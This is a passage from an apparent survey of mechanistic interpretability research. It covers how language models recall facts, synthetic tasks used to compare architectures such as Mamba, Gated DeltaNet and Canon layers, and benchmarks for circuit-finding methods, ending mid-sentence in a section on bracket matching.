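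Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and put out remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They tested this by trying to change a fact. An MLP layer's second matrix, W, can work as a memory in which a vector k that identifies the subject (the key) retrieves a vector v that represents what the model recalls about it (the value). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they found a value that led it to predict "Paris", and changed the matrix to

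W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the subject's key now retrieves the new value. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary and keeps the disturbance to other subjects small. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account, although researchers have since disputed whether a successful edit shows where the original fact was stored.

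Causal tracing quickly became popular. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) calls it a central framework for interpreting models and editing their knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the editing method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used causal tracing on a toy model and found higher scores for the first MLP layer than the second, which it considers consistent with the original result. But the toy model had only two layers, so it could hardly test a claim about middle layers.

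### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Causal tracing suggested where a model might store a fact but did not show how the model selects the fact needed to complete a prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

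Geva and colleagues mainly used attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. Before the softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights, they set the score for the blocked position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. They blocked the last position's access to the subject, or to the rest of the prompt, in nine neighboring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time (five in GPT-J). They blocked several layers together because the information might already have passed between the positions in a layer before any single blocked one.

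Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector holds when the last position uses it, by applying the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. In GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1%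 for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Combining these results, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention passes the relation to the last position.
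3. Attention heads in upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched vector.

To test the third step, they counted a fact as extracted if, in at least one attention layer, the token promoted most at the last position was the one the model finally predicted. The table gives the rates for GPT-2 XL.

| Tokens the last position could not read | Facts extracted by attention |
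| --- | --- |
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the last position itself | 44.4% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% |

Attention passes on the answer and also makes it stand out. The right token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and the attention layer raised it to first. MLP layers at the last position extracted the answer in only 31.3% of cases. In 30.2% of the extractions by attention, Geva and colleagues also found a head whose own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. This complicates the earlier account because it suggests that attention heads store some facts as well as moving them.

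The three steps don't cover every prompt. In nearly a third of cases, no attention layer promoted the answer above all other tokens, even with nothing blocked. Geva and colleagues also caution that converting intermediate vectors into token scores only approximates what the vectors contain, especially in early layers. They chose prompts that the model answered correctly, but a model can also reach correct answers through heuristics.

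More recent work has revised the account of the enrichment step. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. These sets often leave out most of the model's layers and have gaps between the layers they include, but removing any layer from a set harms recall. Enrichment therefore looks more like a series of specific transformations, which differ from fact to fact, than a steady accumulation of facts.

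### Recall as a sum of partial answers

In the three-step account, the model extracts the right attribute from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that many components of Pythia-2.8b are less selective than this. They used prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and calculated how much each attention head added directly to the logit of each possible answer. Since a head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from each token, they could also separate the subject's contribution from the relation's.

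In a subject head, the subject contributes over ten times as much to the right answer as the relation does. For a prompt about the Colosseum, the head promotes facts such as "Italy" and "Rome", whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still promotes "basketball". A relation head has the opposite ratio and promotes many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. MLP layers at the last position mostly promote countries in general, not the right one in particular.

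None of these has to get the answer right alone. In the example below, all the scores are invented.

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The subject heads raise the logit for Rome the most, while the relation heads and MLP layers raise the logit for Spain the most. Italy is the only answer whose logit all four sources raise, and its total is 2.5 higher than either rival's, which makes it about 12 times as probable as either. Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components independently raise the right answer's logit, their outputs differ in kind, and the sum is highest for the right answer even if some of the components' individual outputs are not.

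The same table shows why the choice of wrong answer matters. If a researcher scores the model by the logit of Italy minus that of Spain, the relation heads contribute −0.2 and the MLP layers −0.3, so both look useless or harmful. If the wrong answer is Rome, the relation heads and MLP layers each contribute +1.0, and the subject heads look harmful instead. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the IOI study, where scoring Mary against John leaves out how GPT-2 small comes to predict a name at all.

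Additive recall may also partly explain the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens heads that read A and promote B, but these heads do nothing when the model reads B. Chughtai and colleagues describe this evidence as indirect. Their main results come from a small, handwritten set of facts, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens. They also found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

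Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a mechanism closer to the other possibility, in which the model moves the name to the last position and looks up the fact there. When GPT-2 small is given a prompt such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", two attention heads copy "France" to the last position. A late MLP layer then shifts the prediction from "France" towards "Paris", as if applying a function get_capital(X). The two steps are not fully separate, because one of the heads can also turn some countries into their capitals by itself. Lv, Chen and Zhang report broadly the same steps in models up to Llama-2 7B.

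This conflicts with the finding that MLP layers at the last position promote countries without favoring the right one. The two groups studied different models, relations and prompts, so each description could be true of the cases it was based on. In each account, attention has to connect the subject with the end of the prompt, but the accounts differ on whether it carries a name, a fact or a mixture of facts.

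### Learning facts from invented biographies

These models all learned their facts from large text collections, mostly from the web, so researchers could not control how often a given fact appeared or how it was worded. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, solved this problem by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a unique name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half. A correct answer about someone in the second half had to come from that person's biography.

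When the training data contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Birth date was the exception, at 33%, probably because it always came directly after the name. With five differently worded biographies per person, accuracy rose to 41%, and shuffling the sentences as well raised it to 96.6%.

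Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's final hidden layer at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify a person's employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model appeared to have learned a chain of associations from birth date to university to employer, without linking the employer directly to the person. When the model had been trained on the varied biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts before any of them appeared in the text.

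A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, but here its accuracy rose along with the model's ability to answer questions, which makes the explanation more convincing. The result also qualifies the account from causal tracing, because whether a model stores facts with the subject's name depends on its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that earlier studies found facts in the vectors for names because text on the internet describes the same subject in many ways.

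Mixing questions into the original training data can also make facts retrievable. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying for the test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Adding varied biographies for some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one.

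Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to find out when a model becomes able to recall facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer and tested it on people from its training data, using sentence templates it had not seen applied to them, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help. They compared its error with the lowest error possible using only the overall frequency of each answer, without any information about individuals. If birthplaces were spread evenly over 100 cities, this baseline would be ln 100, or about 4.6.

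The model reached the baseline quickly and then stopped improving. It started to learn facts about individuals only after a plateau whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to attend to names during the plateau. Without that attention, an error in predicting someone's employer produces little useful correction at the person's name, so the MLP layers there learn slowly.

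They tested this by training a new model with attention patterns taken from a checkpoint of an earlier model. Unlike activation patching, this method changes how the model is trained. With attention patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned facts without a plateau. Patterns from early in training were worse than untrained ones, apparently because the earlier model had first learned to attend more to words such as "works for" and less to the name. The experiment shows that useful attention patterns form during the plateau, but not that they are exactly the extraction heads that Geva and colleagues described. Attention from the answer's position to the name did increase during the plateau, as that account would predict.

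The order in which a model learns these parts also matters when someone teaches it new facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it rapidly lost much of what it knew about the old ones, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A small network with no attention behaved similarly. They conclude that the new facts mainly corrupt associations in the MLP layers and leave intact the attention that retrieves those associations. This fits the view that storage and retrieval are separate, at least in a small model that has learned only one kind of text.

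### Setting memory against the prompt

A fact-completion prompt usually gives the model no reason to answer with anything but the stored fact. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced a competing answer by stating something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. The model should answer "Warsaw" if it relies on what it learned in training and "London" if it copies from the prompt. The test combines fact recall with the kind of copying that induction heads perform. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing the world's countries with each other's capitals.

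Because Pythia's training data is public, Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appears in it. Pythia-1.4b was more likely to give the memorized capital when the country was common in the data, and less likely to copy the false capital when that city was common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorized answer more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a related pattern when 38 models were asked for scholarly references: accuracy rose with both model size and the topic's frequency in the training data. Researchers who use only well-known facts may therefore be studying cases where recall is strongest.

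Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favored one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, they identified a memory head that promoted the true capital and an in-context head that promoted the city in the prompt. When they multiplied the memory head's value vector by −0.7, the share of prompts on which the model gave the city from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the memorized capital fell from 43% to 4%. They had less success increasing the share of memorized answers, which reached about 50% at best.

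These figures show how much one head can control, but not that the model normally depends on it that much, because a negative multiplier reverses the head's output instead of just removing it. The reversed output makes the true capital less likely. The memory head mostly promotes words related to geography, and the same change to it did not produce more in-context answers on facts from other fields. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head handles a particular kind of knowledge and does not represent a general preference for the truth.

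In the capitals test, copying and recall compete. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, whose tasks require both. It starts from key-value recall, in which a model has to find the value paired with a given key, and replaces one or both of the exact matches with a relation the model must know from training. For example, "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" should continue with "animal". The model has to use the prompt to find what Mary has, and its own knowledge to classify it.

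The benchmark has 384 tasks, which also include negated sentences and questions about whether a statement is true. GPT-4, the best of the ten models tested, averaged 71.5% but scored below 40% when a task combined negation with recalling two relations from memory. All ten models date from 2024 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Models could often handle the separate parts of a task but still fail when the parts were combined, and this finding is more lasting than the scores.

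Ni and colleagues traced the mechanism in Vicuna-33B on eight tasks that the model performed well. Attention heads near the end of the process attended to the item and retrieved its category, and different relations used different heads for this step. Induction heads and several other kinds of head that helped locate the item recurred across tasks. If this holds more widely, models handle symbols with general components but retrieve facts with components that depend on the kind of fact, which is consistent with the specialized memory head in Pythia. The evidence is limited because Ni and colleagues chose by hand what to follow at each step and left out minor branches of the circuits.

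They also tested whether failures came from heads attending to the wrong tokens. Forcing key heads to attend to the right tokens raised Vicuna-33B's accuracy to around that of Llama-3-70B, a model twice its size. Some improvement is unsurprising, because this intervention supplies the location of the right tokens. But borrowing suitable attention patterns from other heads in Vicuna-33B also helped, though less. On some of the tasks the model failed, other heads had apparently attended to the right item, but the heads that needed to attend to it did not.

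*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines a more ordinary case of combining prompt and memory, the recall of facts that change over time. Completing "In 2010, the president of the United States was" requires a stored fact, but the year in the prompt determines which one. The study found two parallel routes in four open-weight models. In one, the year changes the representation at the subject's last token, and attention heads then read the answer from it. In the other, attention carries the year directly to the prompt's last position, where MLP layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the routes' contributions added together. The first resembles extraction from an enriched subject and the second resembles a lookup at the end of the prompt, so models appear to use both mechanisms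 that earlier studies had treated as competing explanations.

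## The view that synthetic tasks are instruments for comparing models and methods

Both previous views depend on mechanisms recurring across tasks. What a model does with nonsense syllables or the Eiffel Tower matters because it is supposed to show how models handle other text. Some researchers require only that a synthetic task distinguish two model designs or two methods that ordinary tests cannot tell apart. An optician's letter chart is similar, since it looks like nothing people normally read but separates good eyesight from bad. Researchers have used such tasks to compare kinds of language model and to compare interpretability methods. The resulting ranking is useful only if it holds elsewhere, which experiments can check.

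### Key-value recall as a test of architectures

A transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so its computation per token grows with the length of the text. Linear models, which include state space models such as Mamba and linear attention models such as Gated DeltaNet, avoid this by compressing the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. They match transformers on many standard benchmarks but are worse at copying details from earlier in the text.

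Key-value recall isolates that weakness. The prompt lists pairs and ends with one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", which should continue with 3. The pairings are random, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt. Researchers have used the task, often called associative recall, since the recurrent networks of the 2010s. Simran Arora and colleagues made it central to their Zoology study. They and others found that changes to an architecture that improve key-value recall also improve the copying of sequences in natural language. The task helped Arora's group design Based, an architecture that alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which mix each token's vector with those of its close neighbors.

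A model's score on the task does not show how it finds the answer. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained seven kinds of small model on prompts with 32 pairs and then used activation patching. They corrupted the key whose value the prompt asks for (the first C in the example), so that the model could no longer answer. Then they restored the original activation at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value, 3, recovers the answer, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, as happens with induction heads. If restoring it at the final C works, the first layer has already looked up the answer. If restoring it at the first C works, the model has not yet looked up the answer.

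The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models of five kinds.

| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
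| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based and Mamba score less than ten points apart, but patching completely distinguishes the one that uses induction from the one that retrieves the answer in one step. This difference may matter in practice, because earlier theoretical work found that one-step retrieval scales worse than induction as the amount to remember grows.

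A second experiment examined what happens inside Mamba's single step. Mamba also has a short convolution, which by default covers the current token and the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or narrowed it to the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. Widening it by one token sharply increased accuracy. They then patched inside the layer and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any real extent, the convolution moved the key's information to the next key, which in the example is F, and the state space component then retrieved the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore concluded that Mamba does perform induction, since it first associates key and value and then retrieves. The earlier patches had missed this because they were all applied between layers, where they could only detect the result of both steps.

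In key-value recall, the value always sits right after its key, which suits a convolution. Arora and colleagues therefore built a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates strings of symbols and related symbols can be several tokens apart. An English equivalent is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", which should continue with "John". Most architectures used the same mechanism as before, but the ranking changed. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size, and BaseConv, which had never exceeded 8.5% on key-value recall, reached 89.7%. Part of that rise is easy to achieve, because some pairings are more common in the grammar and a model can memorize them. Mamba without its convolution reached 93.4%, and this time it stored the association at the value, as a transformer does.

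So the task affects both which architecture looks best and which mechanism it learns. All of these models were small and each was trained only on one synthetic task, so we can't tell from the study whether the ranking would hold after training on ordinary text.

### Predictions from small models

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who created the invented biographies with Li, argues that ordinary training at the scale most academics can afford is a poor way to compare architectures. When models with 1.3 billion parameters are trained on 100 billion tokens of text, changing the random seed can move a model's benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while the architectures differ by only 1 or 2 points.

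His alternative is five synthetic tasks for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. He rejects key-value recall because shallow models solve it easily, and a test of deep networks should require depth. He also avoids skills better left to a calculator and tasks that depend on very long inputs, where results vary too much between random seeds. Models must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

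One of the tasks, Depo, measures how many steps a model can take internally. The prompt lists links between items in random order, such as "B C, A D, C A, D B", and might ask for the third successor of A. The answer is C, because A leads to D, D to B and B to C. The hardest version requires 16 steps. The other tasks test branching dependencies, arithmetic on memorized tables, ambiguous grammars, and how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.

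Experiments on these tasks led Allen-Zhu to propose Canon layers, which are small convolutions inserted at several points in every layer of a network:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each position receives weighted copies of the vectors at the three positions before it. An induction head needs this kind of information from a previous-token head, and a Canon layer supplies it while adding less than 0.2% to the parameter count. Allen-Zhu treats the induction head only as an illustration, because most of the gain on multi-step tasks came from Canon layers further up the network.

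On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers multiplied the number of steps a transformer could take by roughly two or more. They also raised gated linear attention, one of the simplest linear models, from one step to four. That put it about level with Mamba2, a successor to Mamba. Removing Mamba2's own convolution dropped it to the level of gated linear attention without Canon layers. Allen-Zhu concluded that much of the advantage of the more elaborate linear models came from mixing neighboring tokens, which agrees with what Arora and colleagues found by patching Mamba.

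### The test on 64 large training runs

In *Part 4.2* of the same series, Allen-Zhu checked these predictions on ordinary text. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. A single run at the largest size cost about $100,000. Sixteen runs compared a standard transformer with one with Canon layers. The other 48 compared gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, each with and without the full set of Canon layers. These 48 models all had the same amount of memory.

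| Prediction from the small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in every matched comparison |
| Canon layers help gated linear attention most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Held for training loss, with an exception on benchmarks |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention equals Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Held on the benchmark average |
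| Linear models are worse at retrieving from the prompt | Visible but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models failed | Could not be tested, because nearly all models failed |

The benefit of Canon layers for transformers is small but consistent. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 66.9 to 67.7 and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, from 60.6 to 62.4. MMLU scores can vary by 2 or 3 points between consecutive checkpoints, so Allen-Zhu compared whole training curves. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the plain model's final MMLU score after about 28% fewer tokens. In each of the four settings, even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the benchmark average. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position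 encoding, so the comparison tests both changes together.

The third prediction is more surprising, because the two linear models update their memory differently. Each stores what it has read in a matrix S, and looks something up by multiplying S by a query vector. When a new key k and value v arrive, they compute

Gated linear attention: new S = α · old S + v kᵀ

Gated DeltaNet: new S = α · old S + β (v − α · old S k) kᵀ

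where α makes old contents fade and β sets the strength of the update. (In gated linear attention α is a separate number for each column of S.) The first rule just adds the new pair. The second checks what the memory already returns for k and writes only the correction, which ought to help when keys resemble one another. Without the additional Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet did have the higher benchmark average at every size. With them, the two were within 0.3 points and their training curves nearly coincided, although Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at the largest size.

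Allen-Zhu reports that the second prediction was confirmed at every size, but his benchmark scores support it less consistently. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the average score by 1.2 points for both Mamba2 and gated linear attention, and by 0.5 points for Gated DeltaNet. Training loss, however, ranks gated linear attention first and Mamba2 last at every size and learning rate.

Caution is also warranted because Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, made the predictions and ran the test himself. He trained each configuration at two or three learning rates but never repeated a run with a different random seed, so nobody knows how much scores vary by chance at this scale. A 0.8-point gain on its own would be weak evidence, but the benefit to transformers is unlikely to be luck because it is consistent across sizes and learning rates. He also proposes a more efficient output gate for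 linear models, but the larger-scale evidence for it comes from runs whose results he has not published.

The rankings also don't directly measure mechanisms. Allen-Zhu infers from scores and loss curves that Gated DeltaNet's correction rule mostly supplies information about neighboring tokens, but he did not examine the models' internal computations. Patching experiments like those of Arora and colleagues could test that inference.

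### Retrieval and two-hop questions

With Canon layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet scored above even the improved transformer on the benchmark average at every size, so anyone choosing an architecture by that average would pick a linear model. Allen-Zhu also gave all the models a test close to key-value recall. The prompt states the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and then asks for one of the years. Guessing among the five would be right 20% of the time. These are the results for the models with 8 billion parameters.

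| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | 50.2% at best |

At 500 tokens the failures of the large linear models are fairly mild, and the worst of those with 1.3 billion parameters fell to 72.5%. By 2,000 tokens, still well within every model's training length, the gap is too wide for the choice of seed to explain. The models' memories could easily hold five names and years, so capacity is not the problem either. Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the models fail to store the facts or fail to read them back.

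A more popular synthetic test does not show the gap. It hides a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041" in other text and asks for the number. With 500 tokens of text, all the models scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that such an odd sentence stands out and is easy to keep, while a birth year blends in with the surrounding text. Both tests are synthetic and measure retrieval, so being controlled is not enough to make a task a good instrument.

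The last prediction concerned questions that take two steps. Each prompt, about 100 tokens long, gives the birth years of three people and pairs each person with a new person born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the new people. Chance is 33.3%, and almost every model scored within five points of it. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models that had to answer at once, without worked examples or written reasoning, and they were trained at a far smaller scale than leading models, so the result does not establish a limit on current assistants.

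Allen-Zhu takes the failure as an argument for synthetic training. On a version of Depo, a transformer with Canon layers soon became nearly perfect, while the linear models did poorly on one or two steps. He could not detect this difference with ordinary training, even at $100,000 a run. He may be right that web text contains too few examples of the skill. But he could not confirm the difference on multi-step tasks in his large runs, and it may not matter for models trained on ordinary text. Settling this would require large models trained on enough multi-step examples to score well above chance.

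### Models trained to contain a known circuit

Researchers who compare interpretability methods have a different problem, which is that they have no known correct answer to check the results against. If two methods find different circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, researchers could compare both with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but that set of heads is also an incomplete hypothesis.

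One solution is to build the model around the answer. A tool called Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so its circuit is known exactly. But most of the weights in these transformers are zero, which makes them a poor stand-in for trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, instead trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a circuit of their choosing. They assigned each step of a program to a particular attention head or MLP layer in a new transformer, and trained it with three penalties:

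1. The transformer pays a penalty for wrong answers, as in normal training.
2. The researchers take two inputs and replace one step's value in the program with its value from the other input. They patch the assigned component of the transformer in the same way and penalize any difference between the two outputs.
3. They patch components that have no assigned step and penalize any change in the answer.

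The first two penalties come from an existing method, interchange intervention training, and the third is new. Without the third penalty, a transformer trained to compute 3x + 2 could do so in the assigned component while one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. Its answers would be right, and patching the assigned component would have the expected effect, but the official circuit would omit the spare components' computations. Gupta and colleagues found that spare components affected the output in models trained without the third penalty and had little effect in models trained with it.

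The evidence for even these circuits depends on the kind of ablation used. Replacing components outside the circuits with their averages did no harm, but setting them to zero changed the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The collection has 86 models, 85 based on small programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best overall. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, all at once, did poorly, but a refined version that averages gradients over several points (integrated gradients) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits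 found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of the model it can remove, but ACDC was clearly better on these models, whose circuits are known.

The way the models were trained may have biased this result. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had unusually small gradients, possibly because the models had been trained to perfect scores. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching at a disadvantage, so these methods might do better on a naturally trained model.

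### A shared benchmark for interpretability methods

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores methods mainly on models that were not built for testing them. Four of its five models are pretrained, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small transformer trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench. The benchmark's four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and grade-school science questions from the standard ARC test.

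The first of two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to all of them. It measures faithfulness at each size and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under this curve, which favors circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which favors circuits that match the full model, so a circuit that outperforms the model scores worse. Because the scores cover the whole curve, researchers don't have to agree on the right size for a circuit, though they can still disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

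The table shows some results for the second score, where lower is better. The column for the known circuit instead gives the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Known IOI circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | ARC (harder set), Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
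| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| With integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Overall, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best, especially the variant that averages over inputs. Patching each connection separately should be the most accurate method, since the attribution methods only approximate it. It did best on GPT-2 small, but it did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens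 when many connections are ablated at once. They also acknowledge that the scoring favors methods that use the same kind of ablation as the benchmark.

MIB's second track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. For two-digit addition, the variable might be whether to carry the one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so if a method has found the carry, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the model's activations by training on the hypothesized variable. Sparse autoencoders, a popular way of breaking activations down into features without using such a variable, did no better than the model's individual neurons. For the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice task, for example, distributed alignment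 search scored 79% on Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, compared with 48% for sparse autoencoders and 56% for individual neurons.

No method found the carry convincingly. Scores on Gemma-2 2B were at chance, and the best average on Llama-3.1 was 52%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent a carry at all, or may represent it in a form that these methods cannot detect. A low score would count against the method if the model had been built to contain a carry, but in a pretrained model it could equally count against the hypothesis that the model represents one. Shared scoring therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

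Gupta and colleagues recommend testing methods on their models as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on small, simple circuits will not give faithful results on leading models. Success on small circuits is weaker evidence that a method will work on larger models. Information flow routes, a method that measures the similarity between components' inputs and outputs without intervening on them, tied with the best overall method on the known circuit, at 0.71, but did worse than a random ranking on the same task in Llama-3.1. The variant of attribution patching that did best on the known circuit was also among the best on IOI in all four pretrained models. But on the harder science questions, the most realistic task in the benchmark, it scored 0.37, about twice as far from the full model as the plain version it was meant to improve on.

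## The view that the findings belong to the task

The previous three views all assume that a result on one task will hold for other text, other facts or other models. Sceptics think a mechanism found on a controlled task may result more from the task and the model's training than from anything language models do in general. They argue that many mechanisms can perform the same task, that the training data affects which one a model learns, and that simplifying a task can remove the mechanism researchers wanted to study.

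### Brackets with almost any attention pattern

To continue "( [ { } ]" with ")", a model has to identify the most recent opening bracket that has not been closed. The textbook method uses a stack, a list in which each opening bracket is added to the top and removed when its closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that attended to the bracket on top of the stack, which suggested that transformers learn a similar method.

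Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can solve the task without any such pattern. They considered two-layer models whose first layer records only each bracket's type and nesting depth. In the second layer, the last position adds up contributions from all brackets so far. The model then rescales the sum to a fixed length and passes it to an MLP, which makes the prediction.

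The proof relies on the fact that a completed pair such as "{ }" doesn't affect which closing bracket must come next. Suppose someone inserts the pair into a string β times. Before rescaling, the sum is

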